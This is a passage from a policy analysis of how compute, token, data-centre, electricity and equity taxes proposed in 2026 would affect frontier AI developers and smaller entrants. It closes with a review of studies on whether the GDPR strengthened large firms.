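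The tax requires distinguishing research from everything else, and a developer can try to avoid the tax by recording experiments as customer service. An inspector could subtract the compute used for customers from the company's total and compare the result with its tax return, but the company also supplies the figure for customers. The cap on single runs helps here because a months-long training run would be hard to disguise as something else. Some work is hard to classify even when the company reports honestly. For example, a model that writes code for its own developer's research team is doing the same thing it does for a paying customer. Calero Forero would count any compute, or any AI service bought from outside, that the company controls and that benefits its research.

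A regulator could raise a developer's cap after approving its safety case, a documented argument that the developer can manage faster progress. This would give companies a commercial reason to do safety research. It would also add a compliance duty to the tax, though only developers near the cap would care about it.

Over time the tax would slow developers less. As training methods improve, each unit of compute becomes more valuable, so companies are willing to pay more tax to use it. Calero Forero sees this as both a weakness and a benefit, because a tax lets less unused potential (an overhang) build up than a fixed cap does. To keep the effect constant, a government would have to keep raising the rate.

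### The Casar bill

The most detailed token tax is in the U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), or H.R. 10044, which Representative Casar and two other Democrats introduced on August 6. The money would go to a new agency that funds jobs in fields such as child care, elder care and housing construction. According to Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), the tax is also meant to help cancel out the tax break companies get when they replace a worker with software. The bill is meant to protect jobs, and its stated aims do not include slowing frontier research.

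Under the bill described in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026), each company would pay 2% of the value of tokens or 3% of revenue from AI services, whichever is larger. These starting rates apply while unemployment is 5% or less. Revenue includes some dealings between companies under the same owner, so a developer could not escape the tax by selling its model to its parent company for a nominal price.

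For a developer that earns $10 billion a year from AI services, the revenue calculation gives a tax of $300 million. If the tokens it processes are also worth $10 billion, the token calculation gives $200 million, so the developer pays the larger amount, $300 million. The token calculation produces the larger bill only when the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the revenue. If the developer also processed $8 billion worth of tokens for free users of its chatbot, its tokens would be worth $18 billion and its tax would rise to $360 million.

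Casar told the New York Times, in an answer reprinted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times: The AI Token Tax*, that the bill uses a double calculation because companies might otherwise game the tax by changing the definition of a token. That danger seems small under this bill. A company that made its tokens twice as long would have half as many, each worth about twice as much, so it would owe about the same tax. The token calculation is more useful for taxing companies that give AI away, or include it in a search engine or office software that earns money in other ways. But those tokens have no price, so the tax office would have to estimate their value, and large companies can afford to dispute the estimate.

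The reach of a token tax also depends on which tokens count. Casar's announcement refers to the tokens that companies sell, while PRIA's summary of the bill, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, refers to tokens processed, with an exclusion for some research. A developer that uses thousands of copies of its own model for AI research sells none of those tokens. A tax on sales would therefore not apply to that work, but a tax on all tokens processed would, unless the exclusion covered it.

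Digital Policy Alert's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act (HB 10044) was introduced* (2026) describes the tax as falling on companies that develop a foundation model (a general model that others can adapt to many uses) or sell access to one. Casar promises that it would apply to large AI companies, but neither his announcement nor PRIA's summary specifies how large a company must be.

Even without an exemption, the tax would take little from most entrants, because they have little revenue. At 3%, OpenAI would have owed $390 million on its 2025 revenue of $13 billion. It lost $21 billion that year, so the tax would have been roughly 1% of its spending. At MiniMax and Z.ai, whose revenue covered 17% and 9% of their expenses, the same rate would equal about 0.5% and 0.3% of spending. A laboratory that only does research and sells nothing would owe nothing, which helps entrants but is a serious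 gap if the aim is to slow dangerous research.

The rates would rise with a measure of unemployment called U-4, which includes people who have stopped looking for work because they think they won't find any. In the interview, Casar argues that this ties the tax to the problem it is supposed to solve. But U-4 counts people regardless of why they are out of work, so an ordinary recession would also increase the tax, at a time when start-ups find it hardest to raise money.

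Open-weight models need their own rule, because the company that made the model may not know who is running it. Under the bill, a company that deploys an open-weight model pays the tax if it uses the model to reduce its workforce costs. A hospital that ran such a model to help its existing staff would owe nothing, while one that bought the same help from a closed developer might pay a price that included the 3% tax. Deployers would have a reason to say they were helping their staff rather than replacing them, and tax inspectors would have to judge whether they were. At 3%, few customers would switch to open-weight models for tax reasons alone, but more would if mass unemployment pushed the rate up.

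### Counting units instead of dollars

Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act, which he introduced in September 2026, would tax AI usage, digital advertising and the excess profits of AI companies. Kelly's *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026) describes the bill's purpose as making the companies that benefit most from AI invest in American workers. According to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026), the taxes would fund job programmes and higher unemployment benefits, starting with a $30 billion advance from the Treasury. The bill had no co-sponsors when Kelly introduced it.

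The bill's usage tax puts a price on "computational processing" but defines a unit of it as 10 kilobytes of binary data, as the tax commentator Leahey (2026) points out. Kilobytes measure the amount of data, not the computing used to produce it. Ten kilobytes hold about 1,700 words of plain English, so a mathematical proof that took a model a whole day might fit into one unit, while a 50-megabyte video clip would count as 5,000. A developer of video models would therefore pay far more than a developer of models that reason for a long time and then write a short answer, although the reasoning models are closer to what worries people about the frontier. Developers could also reduce their tax by compressing their files, unless the rules specified a format.

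Other politicians have avoided the question of a unit by leaving the details open. Tom Steyer, who ran for governor of California in 2026, proposed a token tax of a "fraction of a cent" without saying what fraction, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*. His campaign said it would apply to large-scale corporate use and not to consumers. The size of the fraction matters a great deal because companies use tokens by the million. A tax of one thousandth of a cent per token would add $10 per million tokens, which is as much as many models cost to use.

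Any tax per token, per kilobyte or per query also takes a larger share of the price of cheap models. A tax of 50 cents per million tokens would add 2.5% to the price of a leading model that sells at $20 per million, but 50% to the price of a weaker rival that sells at $1. Customers would have less reason to choose the cheaper model, and entrants that compete on price would lose business to the incumbents. The tax would also push customers towards the most capable models, which people worried about frontier AI would not want. Casar's bill avoids this by charging a percentage of value, which adds the same proportion to both prices.

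Calero Forero objects to flat token taxes for different reasons. The gravest risks come from how capable the best models are, and a tax on all use does little to limit that capability, except by leaving less revenue for research. A flat tax is also poorly aimed at protecting jobs, because it taxes a tool that makes a nurse more productive as much as one that replaces her. The essay instead proposes a tax on use that rises with the model's capability, provided that more capable models turn out to replace more workers. This plan is more tentative than the research tax because there is no reliable way to measure capability for tax purposes, and because customers will switch to open-weight models that they run themselves if the rate goes too high.

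### Would small developers prefer a tax?

In a 2026 argument for taxing AI, Faivre and Cen claim that taxes burden small companies less than new compliance regimes do. The earlier example partly supports this claim, because the smallest developer lost far more to a $20 million legal duty than to a 10% compute tax. But a duty that cost $1 million a year would take only 2% of that developer's budget, compared with 7% for the tax, so the developer would prefer the duty.

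Taxes also create paperwork. To pay a research tax, a company has to record every experiment and separate research from other work. Under a token tax, it may have to put a value on tokens it never sold. If the paperwork costs $1 million a year, the smallest developer spends another 2% of its budget and the largest spends another 0.005%. A threshold exempts small companies from the tax, but they may still need records to prove they are below it. Revenue is the simplest tax base for them, because they already count it for other taxes.

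### Slowing AI or raising money

In their Tax Policy Center commentary *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, Gordon and Patel complain that lawmakers are debating which tax to choose before deciding what it is for. According to Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, their main warning is that a specific tax on AI would slow its adoption but might not raise enough to help with the national debt. The tax would raise less if companies responded by using less AI.

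How much the two aims conflict depends on how strongly companies respond to higher prices. The table assumes that companies would buy $100 billion of compute a year without a tax, and that sellers keep their pre-tax prices the same. A weak response means that a 1% price rise reduces purchases by about 0.5%, and a strong response means a reduction of about 3%.

| Tax rate | Weak response: fall in purchases | Weak response: revenue | Strong response: fall in purchases | Strong response: revenue |
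|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | $9.5 billion | 25% | $7.5 billion |
| 50% | 18% | $40.8 billion | 70% | $14.8 billion |
| 100% | 29% | $70.7 billion | 88% | $12.5 billion |

If companies respond strongly to the tax, Gordon and Patel's warning holds. Raising the rate from 50% to 100% slows them further but loses the state $2.3 billion. If they respond weakly, a very high tax raises a large sum and cuts purchases by more than a quarter. The conflict in that case is political, since a legislature that wants revenue can raise plenty at a rate too low to slow companies much.

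The rates in current proposals are low. Casar's bill starts at 2% and 3%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a 3% tax on revenue from the use of models, and Gabriel Weinberg, who founded the search company DuckDuckGo, said his company would pay 10% on its tokens, according to Osmonbekov. OpenAI's tax of $390 million under Casar's rate would have equalled 2% of its R&D spending in 2025, when that spending more than doubled. A tax of this size would hardly slow frontier development or raise much money. Companies would need $1 trillion of AI revenue for a 3% tax to raise $30 billion, the sum that Kelly's bill would advance to its fund.

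Revenue could still grow quickly, because the industry is growing. If a tax held an industry to tripling in size when it would otherwise have quadrupled, the state would collect three times as much as before and would also have slowed AI. Casar relies on this growth to defend a token tax against economists who prefer to tax corporate profits. They object that a token tax discourages businesses from using AI even where it is worthwhile, while a profits tax lets them benefit fully from AI and takes a share afterwards. He replies that AI use will grow along with the unemployment it causes, while corporate profits may have little to do with AI. For someone who wants to slow AI, discouraging its use is an advantage of the token tax.

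Purchases of taxed AI can also fall without any reduction in AI development or use. A developer may move its experiments to another country, relabel research as customer service or split into smaller companies, and a customer may switch to an open-weight model. In each case, the response to the tax looks strong in the tax office's figures, but the work continues and the state loses the revenue.

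## What do taxes on big technology companies and data centres do to AI developers?

Even without taxing compute, data or tokens, a government can make AI more expensive by taxing the profits, revenue or shares of the companies that develop and host it, or by charging their data centres more for electricity. Lawmakers have mostly proposed these measures to raise money or to protect households from higher power bills. OpenAI and Anthropic own little hardware, so much of the effect on them depends on how much of the added cost the companies that rent it to them can pass on.

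### Why a profits tax misses most laboratories

Companies pay corporate income tax only on profits. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI are not profitable, so they pay no federal corporate income tax, as Ramzanali points out. Raising the rate would not change that while they are losing money.

Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia make large profits and supply much of the hardware behind AI, but they pay far less than the standard federal corporate tax rate of 21%. Ramzanali's October 2026 catalogue for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator gives effective rates of 7.9% for Alphabet, 3.6% for Meta, 2.4% for Microsoft and 1.4% for Amazon. The five companies received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025 and were five of the six largest recipients among American public companies.

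One of these breaks is 100% bonus depreciation, which lets a company deduct the full price of equipment from its taxable profit in the first year, rather than over several years as it normally would. Suppose a profitable cloud company buys $10 billion of chips and would otherwise deduct $2 billion a year for five years. At a tax rate of 21%, it saves $2.1 billion either way, but with bonus depreciation it saves the whole sum in the first year instead of $420 million a year. If the company could earn 8% a year on the money, having it early is worth about $290 million. Ending the break would therefore cost the company about as much as a 3% tax on new chips.

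Michel (2026), in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, argues that the immediate deduction for equipment is not a subsidy. Employers deduct wages in full in the year they pay them, so deducting equipment immediately treats machines and workers alike. Michel adds that companies must still write off most buildings other than factories over three to four decades. The advantage to a data-centre owner therefore comes mainly from chips and other equipment. Withdrawing the deduction would make those chips more expensive to own, whether or not it counts as a subsidy.

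Like other deductions, bonus depreciation immediately benefits only profitable owners. Ending it would therefore reduce Google's or Meta's advantage over a loss-making rival that owns its hardware. It could also hurt laboratories that rent hardware, if the owners now pass on some of the tax saving through lower rents.

The timing of deductions can matter more than the tax rate. Suppose Google spends $100 million on experiments that later bring in $120 million, and it can deduct the cost immediately. After tax, the experiments cost $79 million and bring in $94.8 million at a 21% rate, or cost $65 million and bring in $78 million at a 35% rate. The return is 20% in both cases, so the higher rate gives Google little reason to cancel the work. A loss-making laboratory has no taxable profit to deduct the cost from, so it has to find the full $100 million itself.

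Two Senate proposals, neither of which is law, would withdraw the tax break from data centres. Senator Mark Warner's *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would end bonus depreciation for AI data centres. Senator Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Finance Committee, released draft legislation in October that would also remove research tax credits and the benefits of investing in "opportunity zones", which are areas the government wants to develop.

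A more ambitious plan would tax the most profitable companies at higher rates worldwide. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* suggests building on an international agreement for a 15% minimum tax on multinationals with revenue of at least €750 million. Less profitable companies would pay their country's ordinary rate, which would favour entrants. But the minimum tax does not apply to American multinationals, which include all the leading developers. Windfall Trust also acknowledges that higher rates on large companies would encourage them to split up or move their profits.

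### Digital services taxes

Several countries tax the revenue of large online companies instead of their profits, because a company like Google can take in a lot of revenue in a country while reporting little profit there. France's digital services tax takes 3% of revenue from advertising and online platforms. It covers only companies with worldwide revenue of at least €750 million and French revenue of at least €25 million. According to EconoFact's *The US – EU Dispute Over Digital Services Taxes*, the tax applies to Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft, but to few if any French companies apart from the advertising business Criteo. Austria, Spain and Turkey use the same worldwide threshold, while Britain's is £500 million.

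A tax on revenue takes a larger share of profit from companies with thin margins. A 3% tax equals 12% of profit for a company with a 25% margin, but 60% for one with a 5% margin (Enache, 2026, *Are Digital Services Taxes a Viable Solution for the EU Budget?*). A loss-making company also has to pay it. The tax can also apply several times along a chain of companies. In an example from the travel industry, a 3% tax takes about 39% of the companies' combined income (Cole, 2026, *Taxing the Matchmakers*).

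These taxes would therefore apply to a loss-making laboratory if they covered what it sells. Most cover advertising, marketplaces, search engines, social media or user data, and do not list chatbot subscriptions or fees for using a model. They could apply to a laboratory that sold advertising in its chatbot.

The table compares the tax rates that the Tax Foundation compiled in April 2026 with the surcharges that Google adds to advertisers' bills, listed in *Google's Fees for International Ads Explained* (2026).

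| Country | Tax rate in 2026 | Google's surcharge, November 2026 | Google's surcharge from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| France | 3% | 2% | 3% |
| Italy | 3% | 2.5% | 3% |
| Spain | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Turkey | 5%, falling to 2.5% in 2027 | 4.5% | 2.25% |
| United Kingdom | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Other companies have done the same. The Keyword's *Meta to Charge Advertisers Location Fees in Six Countries* reports fees of 2% to 5%. Tax Notes quotes Amazon as saying it had no choice but to pass the French tax on to businesses that sell through its marketplace. When Canada introduced a tax, Amazon added a 3% fee there. One seller told The Logic (2025) that his company's monthly payments would have covered another employee's wages.

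A customer who is billed a surcharge may not bear the whole tax. Google sells much of its advertising by auction, and an advertiser who expects a 3% surcharge may bid about 3% less. Amazon's fees are better evidence because Amazon sets them directly. *Navigating the Amazon* (Muddasani and Langenmayr, 2025) estimated that Amazon raised its fees by about half the tax on average. A newer version of the study put the increase at roughly the full tax in most countries. Both versions found that sellers largely passed the increase on to consumers.

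Sellers may not always pass on so much of the cost. *Incidence of Platform Fees* (Tsai, 2021) examined two earlier increases in Amazon's fees that affected only some products, and found that sellers passed on about 45%. Both studies indicate that the platform can shift much of the cost, but they differ on how much of it small businesses absorb.

The United States has long objected that these taxes single out American companies. In 2025, the White House told its trade officials to consider reopening investigations into six countries' taxes, and President Trump threatened tariffs, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration warns France and other nations about tax on Big Tech*. Google's *Country-specific fees in Display & Video 360* reports that Canada stopped applying its tax and formally repealed it in March 2026. Turkey is cutting its rate, and a French budget that would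 have doubled the rate to 6% failed in parliament. But the taxes in the table remain in force. Britain, France, Italy, Spain and Austria collected about $3.6 billion in 2025, according to *2026 Status of Key Digital Services Taxes* (2026) by CCIA, the technology industry's lobby group.

That sum is about 0.5% of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend on capital projects in 2026. These companies also pass on much of the tax, so it can do little to slow their AI work. The trade dispute could do more harm to an entrant. When the US Trade Representative threatened fees or restrictions on European services, it named the French AI developer Mistral among the companies that benefit from access to the American market, according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*.

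### A levy on ownership

Senator Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would make AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales pay a one-time tax of 50% in stock, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). A public fund would hold the shares and spend the income on payments to citizens and services such as health care and housing. Sanders released the text in June 2026, and Roll Call considered it unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress.

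The threshold would clearly cover OpenAI and Anthropic. Companies with other businesses would have to separate their AI operations so that the tax applied only to those operations. The separation might affect Google as much as the tax itself, because Google can currently use advertising profits to fund its AI research.

The levy would not change the price of a training run, because chips and electricity would cost the same. The company would pay no cash, but its existing shareholders, including employees paid partly in stock, would own half as much of it.

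The levy would make it harder to raise money even before it took effect. Suppose a laboratory wants $10 billion from new investors and will be worth $100 billion once it has the money. Without a levy, it can offer them 10% of its shares. If they expect the levy to take half their stake, they will ask for 20%. The founders then give up twice as much for the same sum, and may decide to raise less.

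After the levy, new investors would have no reason to demand this discount if they believed the government would never impose another levy. They might still worry that it would, or about how the fund would use its votes. If the tax also applied to companies that crossed the $200 million line later, entrants would face a further problem, because their investors would have to expect to lose half of any success. If the tax applied only once, to companies above the line at the start, later entrants would escape it and attract investors more easily than their rivals.

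The fund could spend up to 5% of the average value of its shares each year. It could not sell any shares, so the money would have to come from dividends. For a laboratory worth $1 trillion, the fund's half would be worth $500 billion, and 5% of that is $25 billion. To pay the fund that much, the laboratory would have to pay $50 billion in dividends to all its shareholders, more than the cash OpenAI expects to use up in 2026. Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies make no profit. If the fund pressed them for dividends anyway, the money would come out of their research budgets.

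Sanders also wants the public to be able to block harmful AI developments through the fund's voting shares. This could slow frontier work more directly than the financial loss. But the president would appoint the fund's seven board members, subject to Senate approval, and a president who wanted faster development could choose people who agreed.

### Wyden's tax on data-centre operators

Wyden's October draft would also tax data-centre operators and use the money to help workers, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026), published in August, describes how the tax might work. An operator would pay a "low single-digit" percentage of its data centres' gross receipts. Small local operators would be exempt unless they sold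 to a hyperscaler (one of the largest cloud companies). For most operators, the tax would also fall in proportion to the share of their equipment installed before 2024.

Like a tax on rental bills, a tax on receipts would normally miss companies that use their own data centres. The August proposal would therefore assign a minimum level of receipts to the largest operators, such as those with more than $25 billion of data-centre assets. The minimum would include part of the cost of the buildings and equipment, a year's running costs and a profit margin. If the minimum came to $4.6 billion for a data centre that Google used only for itself, Google would owe $92 million under a 2% tax. A landlord that earned $5 billion from a similar site would owe $100 million.

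The same minimum would apply to any data centre that sold more than half its services to a customer spending at least $2 billion a year on them. Anthropic and OpenAI both spend more than that on compute. They could not help a data centre's owner avoid the tax by agreeing on an artificially low rent and compensating the owner in another way, such as guaranteeing its loans.

The Democratic staff expect the largest cloud companies to bear most of the tax. This is more likely at first than later, because landlords cannot quickly build more data centres and already charge as much as they can in a tight market. If the elasticity of demand is 0.5 and the elasticity of supply is only 0.2 in the first year, tenants would bear 29% of the tax under the pass-through formula given earlier. If landlords could adjust their building plans over several years and the elasticity of supply rose to 5, tenants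 would bear 91%. Existing contracts could change this split if they specify who pays a new tax.

In the long run, independent laboratories would probably bear much of the tax on the data centres they use. A small developer could avoid it by renting from an exempt local operator, as long as that operator had enough modern chips. The August proposal leaves open how foreign data centres would be treated, although it would tax services that data centres in space provide to American customers. President Trump has separately planned a tax on data centres built abroad.

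### Charges for electricity

Virginia, the largest data-centre market in the United States, has taxed data centres' electricity use since July 2026. Operators pay 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour at facilities with at least one megawatt of electrical capacity, including those that generate their own power. Governor Abigail Spanberger, who proposed the tax, describes it in a statement as a way of making data centres pay their fair share. It will expire in June 2028 unless lawmakers extend it.

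The tax is small relative to the price of AI computing. If a chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, and rents for $3 an hour, the tax is about 1.5 cents an hour, or 0.5% of the rental price. A data centre that used one gigawatt all year would owe about $96 million.

The state will also refund anything it collects above $600 million a year, according to Williams Mullen's *Virginia Budget Creates New Electricity Consumption Tax for Data Centers* (2026). Operators would reach that limit if they used 6.2 gigawatts on average. If their use then doubled, the refund would cut the average tax to about half a cent per kilowatt-hour, so the tax would do less to slow growth as the industry expands.

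When several companies share a site, the one responsible for the electricity account owes the tax. That may be the landlord or a large tenant, and their contract may shift the cost to the other. A developer that rents chips by the hour would be affected only if its supplier raised prices, and it could rent chips located in another state instead.

Virginia's sales-tax exemption still saves data centres more than the state's new electricity tax costs them. The exemption covers equipment and software for data centres that meet conditions on investment and jobs. *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax* (Wingfield, 2026) reports that they bought $33.2 billion of equipment and software under the exemption in the 2025 fiscal year. At the state's basic sales-tax rate of 5.3%, that saved them about $1.8 billion, three times the maximum the electricity tax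 can raise in a year. Lawmakers considered repealing the exemption in 2026 but kept it. Their study of the exemption and other ways to raise money from data centres is due on 15 December.

In July 2025, Ohio's utility regulator approved a tariff for data centres served by the power company AEP Ohio. New data centres that need more than 25 megawatts must pay for at least 85% of the capacity they contract for, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. The tariff is meant to protect other customers from paying for power lines that data centres requested and then did not use.

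A data centre that reserves 100 megawatts must pay for at least 85, so if it uses only 50, each megawatt it uses costs 1.7 times as much. A large cloud company can fill spare capacity with other customers' work. A newer cloud company that built the site for one laboratory has fewer ways to fill it, and will probably ask that laboratory to sign a long, non-cancellable lease. Anthropic can sign such contracts, but a start-up with two years of funding cannot credibly promise 12 years of payments.

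Smaller entrants may avoid the tariff. About 18,000 chips, at 1.4 kilowatts each, would fit under the 25-megawatt threshold. A developer with MiniMax's $141 million a year for R&D compute could rent only about 5,400 chips around the clock at $3 an hour each.

Congress has not agreed on a national approach to data centres' electricity costs. The House of Representatives passed a bill to protect households from these costs, but a Democratic senator blocked it in September because it did not go far enough, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans* (2026). Representative Andrea Salinas's *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would create a federal tax on data-centre electricity. Unlike Virginia's tax, a federal one would give developers no reason to move between states.

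## Did the GDPR strengthen large firms?

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is a real-world test of whether legal duties favour large companies. Lawmakers wanted it to protect people's privacy and let data move freely within the EU. It took effect on 25 May 2018 for companies of every size, and economists have since compared websites, apps, start-ups and cloud customers before and after that date. Afterwards, Google gained ground on its rivals, though the gain was small or short-lived, and young European companies attracted less investment than similar American ones. The evidence that the law drove small companies out of business is weaker.

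Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal ground, such as consent, for each use of personal data. It must state the purpose in advance and use no more data than that purpose requires. People can ask to see, correct or delete their data. The company must also keep records, protect the data, report breaches and assess risky uses. The rules also cover foreign companies that serve people in the EU.

The maximum GDPR fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. €20 million is more than 4% of revenue for any company with revenue below €500 million, so a small company could in theory lose a larger share of its revenue than Google could. Many fines are far below the maximum. Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues collected 1,730 published fines for *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024) and found that a quarter were below €2,000.

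Some of these duties have fixed costs. A data protection officer may cost the same however much data the company holds, while the cost of answering people's requests grows with the number of customers. Demirer and colleagues cite surveys that estimate compliance costs from $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses to $70 million for the largest companies.

### Websites kept Google and dropped its rivals

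Most websites rely on outside vendors to place advertisements, count visitors and host videos. Under the GDPR, a website may be liable for what a vendor does with visitors' data, so each vendor it uses adds legal risk.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, repeatedly recorded the vendors used by more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018, with software that made each visit appear to come from France. A week after the GDPR took effect, the average number of vendors per site had fallen by about 15%, from 14.5 to 12.4. Three quarters of the drop came within two days of the law taking effect, which makes other causes unlikely.

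Small vendors lost the most. Economists often measure concentration by adding up the squares of each company's percentage share of the market, which gives 10,000 for a monopoly and close to zero for a market of many tiny companies. This index rose by 17%, from 146 to 171. Google's share of links between websites and vendors grew from 28.8% to 31.9%, and Facebook's from 3.4% to 3.6%. Among vendors other than Google and Facebook, concentration fell by 6%. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, and dropped only one, kept Google's 98.9% of the time.

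Google and Facebook still lost business in absolute terms. For example, the share of websites using Google Analytics, which measures visits, fell from 78% to 72%. A law can therefore increase a company's market share while reducing its number of customers.

Johnson and colleagues found little evidence for economists' prediction, made before the GDPR, that consent rules would help large companies because people would more readily agree to share data with a familiar name. Concentration rose almost as much among sites without a known tool for requesting consent (17%) as among sites with one (20%). The websites themselves had chosen the large vendors, either because their products were better or because they seemed legally safer. Legal safety probably mattered, since concentration rose by 19% among vendors likely to handle personal data and by only 6% among the others.

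The effect had mostly disappeared by the end of 2018:

| Type of service | Vendors per site before the law | Change in concentration after 1 week | Change in concentration after 27 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All vendors | 14.5 | +17.3% | +0.6% |
| Advertising | 4.4 | +25.3% | +6.3% |
| Hosting | 1.8 | +2.3% | −1.5% |
| Audience measurement | 1.3 | +5.8% | −0.2% |
| Social media | 0.8 | +3.8% | −3.6% |
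| Privacy compliance | 0.02 | +4.9% | +56.5% |

Weak enforcement is one likely reason for the rebound in websites' use of vendors. Regulators criticised this industry repeatedly but did not fine it until December 2020, so websites may have concluded that they could safely add vendors again. The use of vendors had also been growing by about 6% a year before the law, so some of the rebound may be ordinary growth. Johnson and colleagues trust their one-week figures more than the later ones because almost every large website has some European visitors, which leaves no clean comparison group.

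A second study found a much smaller effect. Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, followed more than 110,000 websites from a year before the law took effect to six months after. Google's share rose by 0.3 percentage points, from 29.7%, and the concentration index rose by 1.7%. Google gained 1.4 points in audience measurement and 0.4 in advertising, but lost 1.1 in video players.

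Several differences between the two studies could explain the gap. Peukert and colleagues used data from computers in California, which websites may have treated as American visitors, whom the law often does not protect. They also allowed for existing trends and counted all of Google's services as one company, while Johnson and colleagues used an index that counted them separately. Both studies found that Google gained on its rivals in advertising and audience measurement, where personal data matters most.

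### Investors became more cautious

Venture capitalists are professional investors who buy shares in young companies. Jia, Jin and Wagman compared monthly venture deals in the EU and the United States from January 2014 to April 2019. The number of deals in the EU fell by 26% relative to the United States after the GDPR took effect, according to *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a summary by the study's publisher, INFORMS. The drop was 34% for early-stage deals and 30% for companies less than three years old. A comparison with the rest of the world gave similar results, so a boom in American deals is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

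These falls are relative to a trend. Venture investment in the EU kept growing until 2021, but apparently more slowly than it would have without the GDPR. The study also ends less than a year after the law took effect, and the falls were largest in the first six months.

Investors may have stayed away because they expected European start-ups to earn less, or because they found the legal risk hard to judge. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) separated these explanations by comparing American and European investors in the same market. Lower expected profits should deter both groups about equally, but American investors have more trouble finding out whether a start-up in Berlin complies with European law.

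The number of EU deals led by American investors fell by 21%. Deals led by European investors fell by 13%, though that drop could be due to chance. The probability of a joint deal between American and European investors rose by 37%, mostly because Americans joined deals that Europeans led. This is consistent with American investors wanting a local partner to check the legal risks. This study gives the clearest evidence of any GDPR study that investor caution was a separate cause.

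Neither study measures the market share of large companies. The burden still falls mainly on entrants, which usually depend on outside money.

### Did small developers leave the market?

In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the rate at which new apps appeared fell by 47%. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within a year fell by nearly as much, so the missing apps included some that people would have used. Janßen and colleagues estimate that the drop in new apps would eventually reduce the benefit people get from apps by 32%.

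Their explanation fits the theory of fixed costs, since many small apps did not earn enough to cover their legal costs. New apps also had more users on average after the law took effect, as would be expected if only the more promising ones were still worth releasing.

However, the law is probably not responsible for all of these exits. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) objected that the study has no comparison group and probably overestimates how many exits the law caused. Janßen and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to find apps outside the law's reach to use as a comparison. Martin and von Grafenstein (2026) point out in *Innovation and the GDPR* that Google changed its review process and deliberately removed low-quality apps at around the same time, that Apple's store saw no comparable wave of exits, and that Europe provided less than 18% of the Google store's app revenue.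 A developer in Brazil or India with few European users would have had little reason to delete an app because of the GDPR.

A survey of 650 German app developers by Janßen and colleagues in October 2019 is better evidence of fixed costs. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to release a finished app. Asked about the difficulties, 85% named administrative burdens and 48% named additional costs. The survey missed developers who had already left the business, so it may understate the effect. It shows that compliance costs led developers to drop some apps, but it doesn't show that large developers gained the users.

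### Who lost access to data?

The GDPR may also hurt companies by leaving them with less data. Demirer and colleagues used records from one of the largest cloud providers to compare companies that used data centres only in Europe with similar ones that used them only in the United States, about 37,000 companies in total. Two years after the law took effect, the European companies stored 26% less data and used 15% less computing power than would be expected from the trends among the American ones.

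From these changes, Demirer and colleagues calculated that the law raised the cost of using data by an average of 22%. It raised total production costs by only 0.1% to 0.6%, because companies spent far more on computation than on data storage, and even more on staff and other expenses. The cost of data rose less for larger companies and for those that relied more on computation.

Martin and von Grafenstein reject this method, and with it the study's earlier estimate of a 20% increase. The calculation assumes that the GDPR makes storing data more expensive than computing with it, but the law regulates both. They also find it odd that manufacturers' cloud use fell the most, since software companies handle more personal data. Investment in AI more than doubled in the United States between 2018 and 2020 while it stagnated in Europe, which could explain why American companies' cloud use grew faster.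 European and American trends were similar before the law and diverged at about the time it took effect, but the AI boom began in the same year.

Access to data may matter more than its cost. Martin and von Grafenstein describe a well-known company that asked its customers for consent again after the GDPR. The share who agreed to some data collection rose from 57% to 72%, but only 3.5% agreed to let the company share their data with others. An established company can therefore keep learning from its own customers, while a newcomer that would have bought such data finds little for sale.

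The closest evidence on AI comes from a California privacy law that is weaker than the GDPR. Martin and von Grafenstein report a study by Canayaz, Kantorovitch and Mihet of companies that sell voice-controlled AI products. After California restricted trade in personal data, companies with large data collections of their own invested more than those without, and gained more in customer satisfaction and financial performance. This is better evidence for the loss-of-data channel than any of the GDPR studies, which mostly measure how much data companies used rather than which companies could get it.

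### What the reviews conclude

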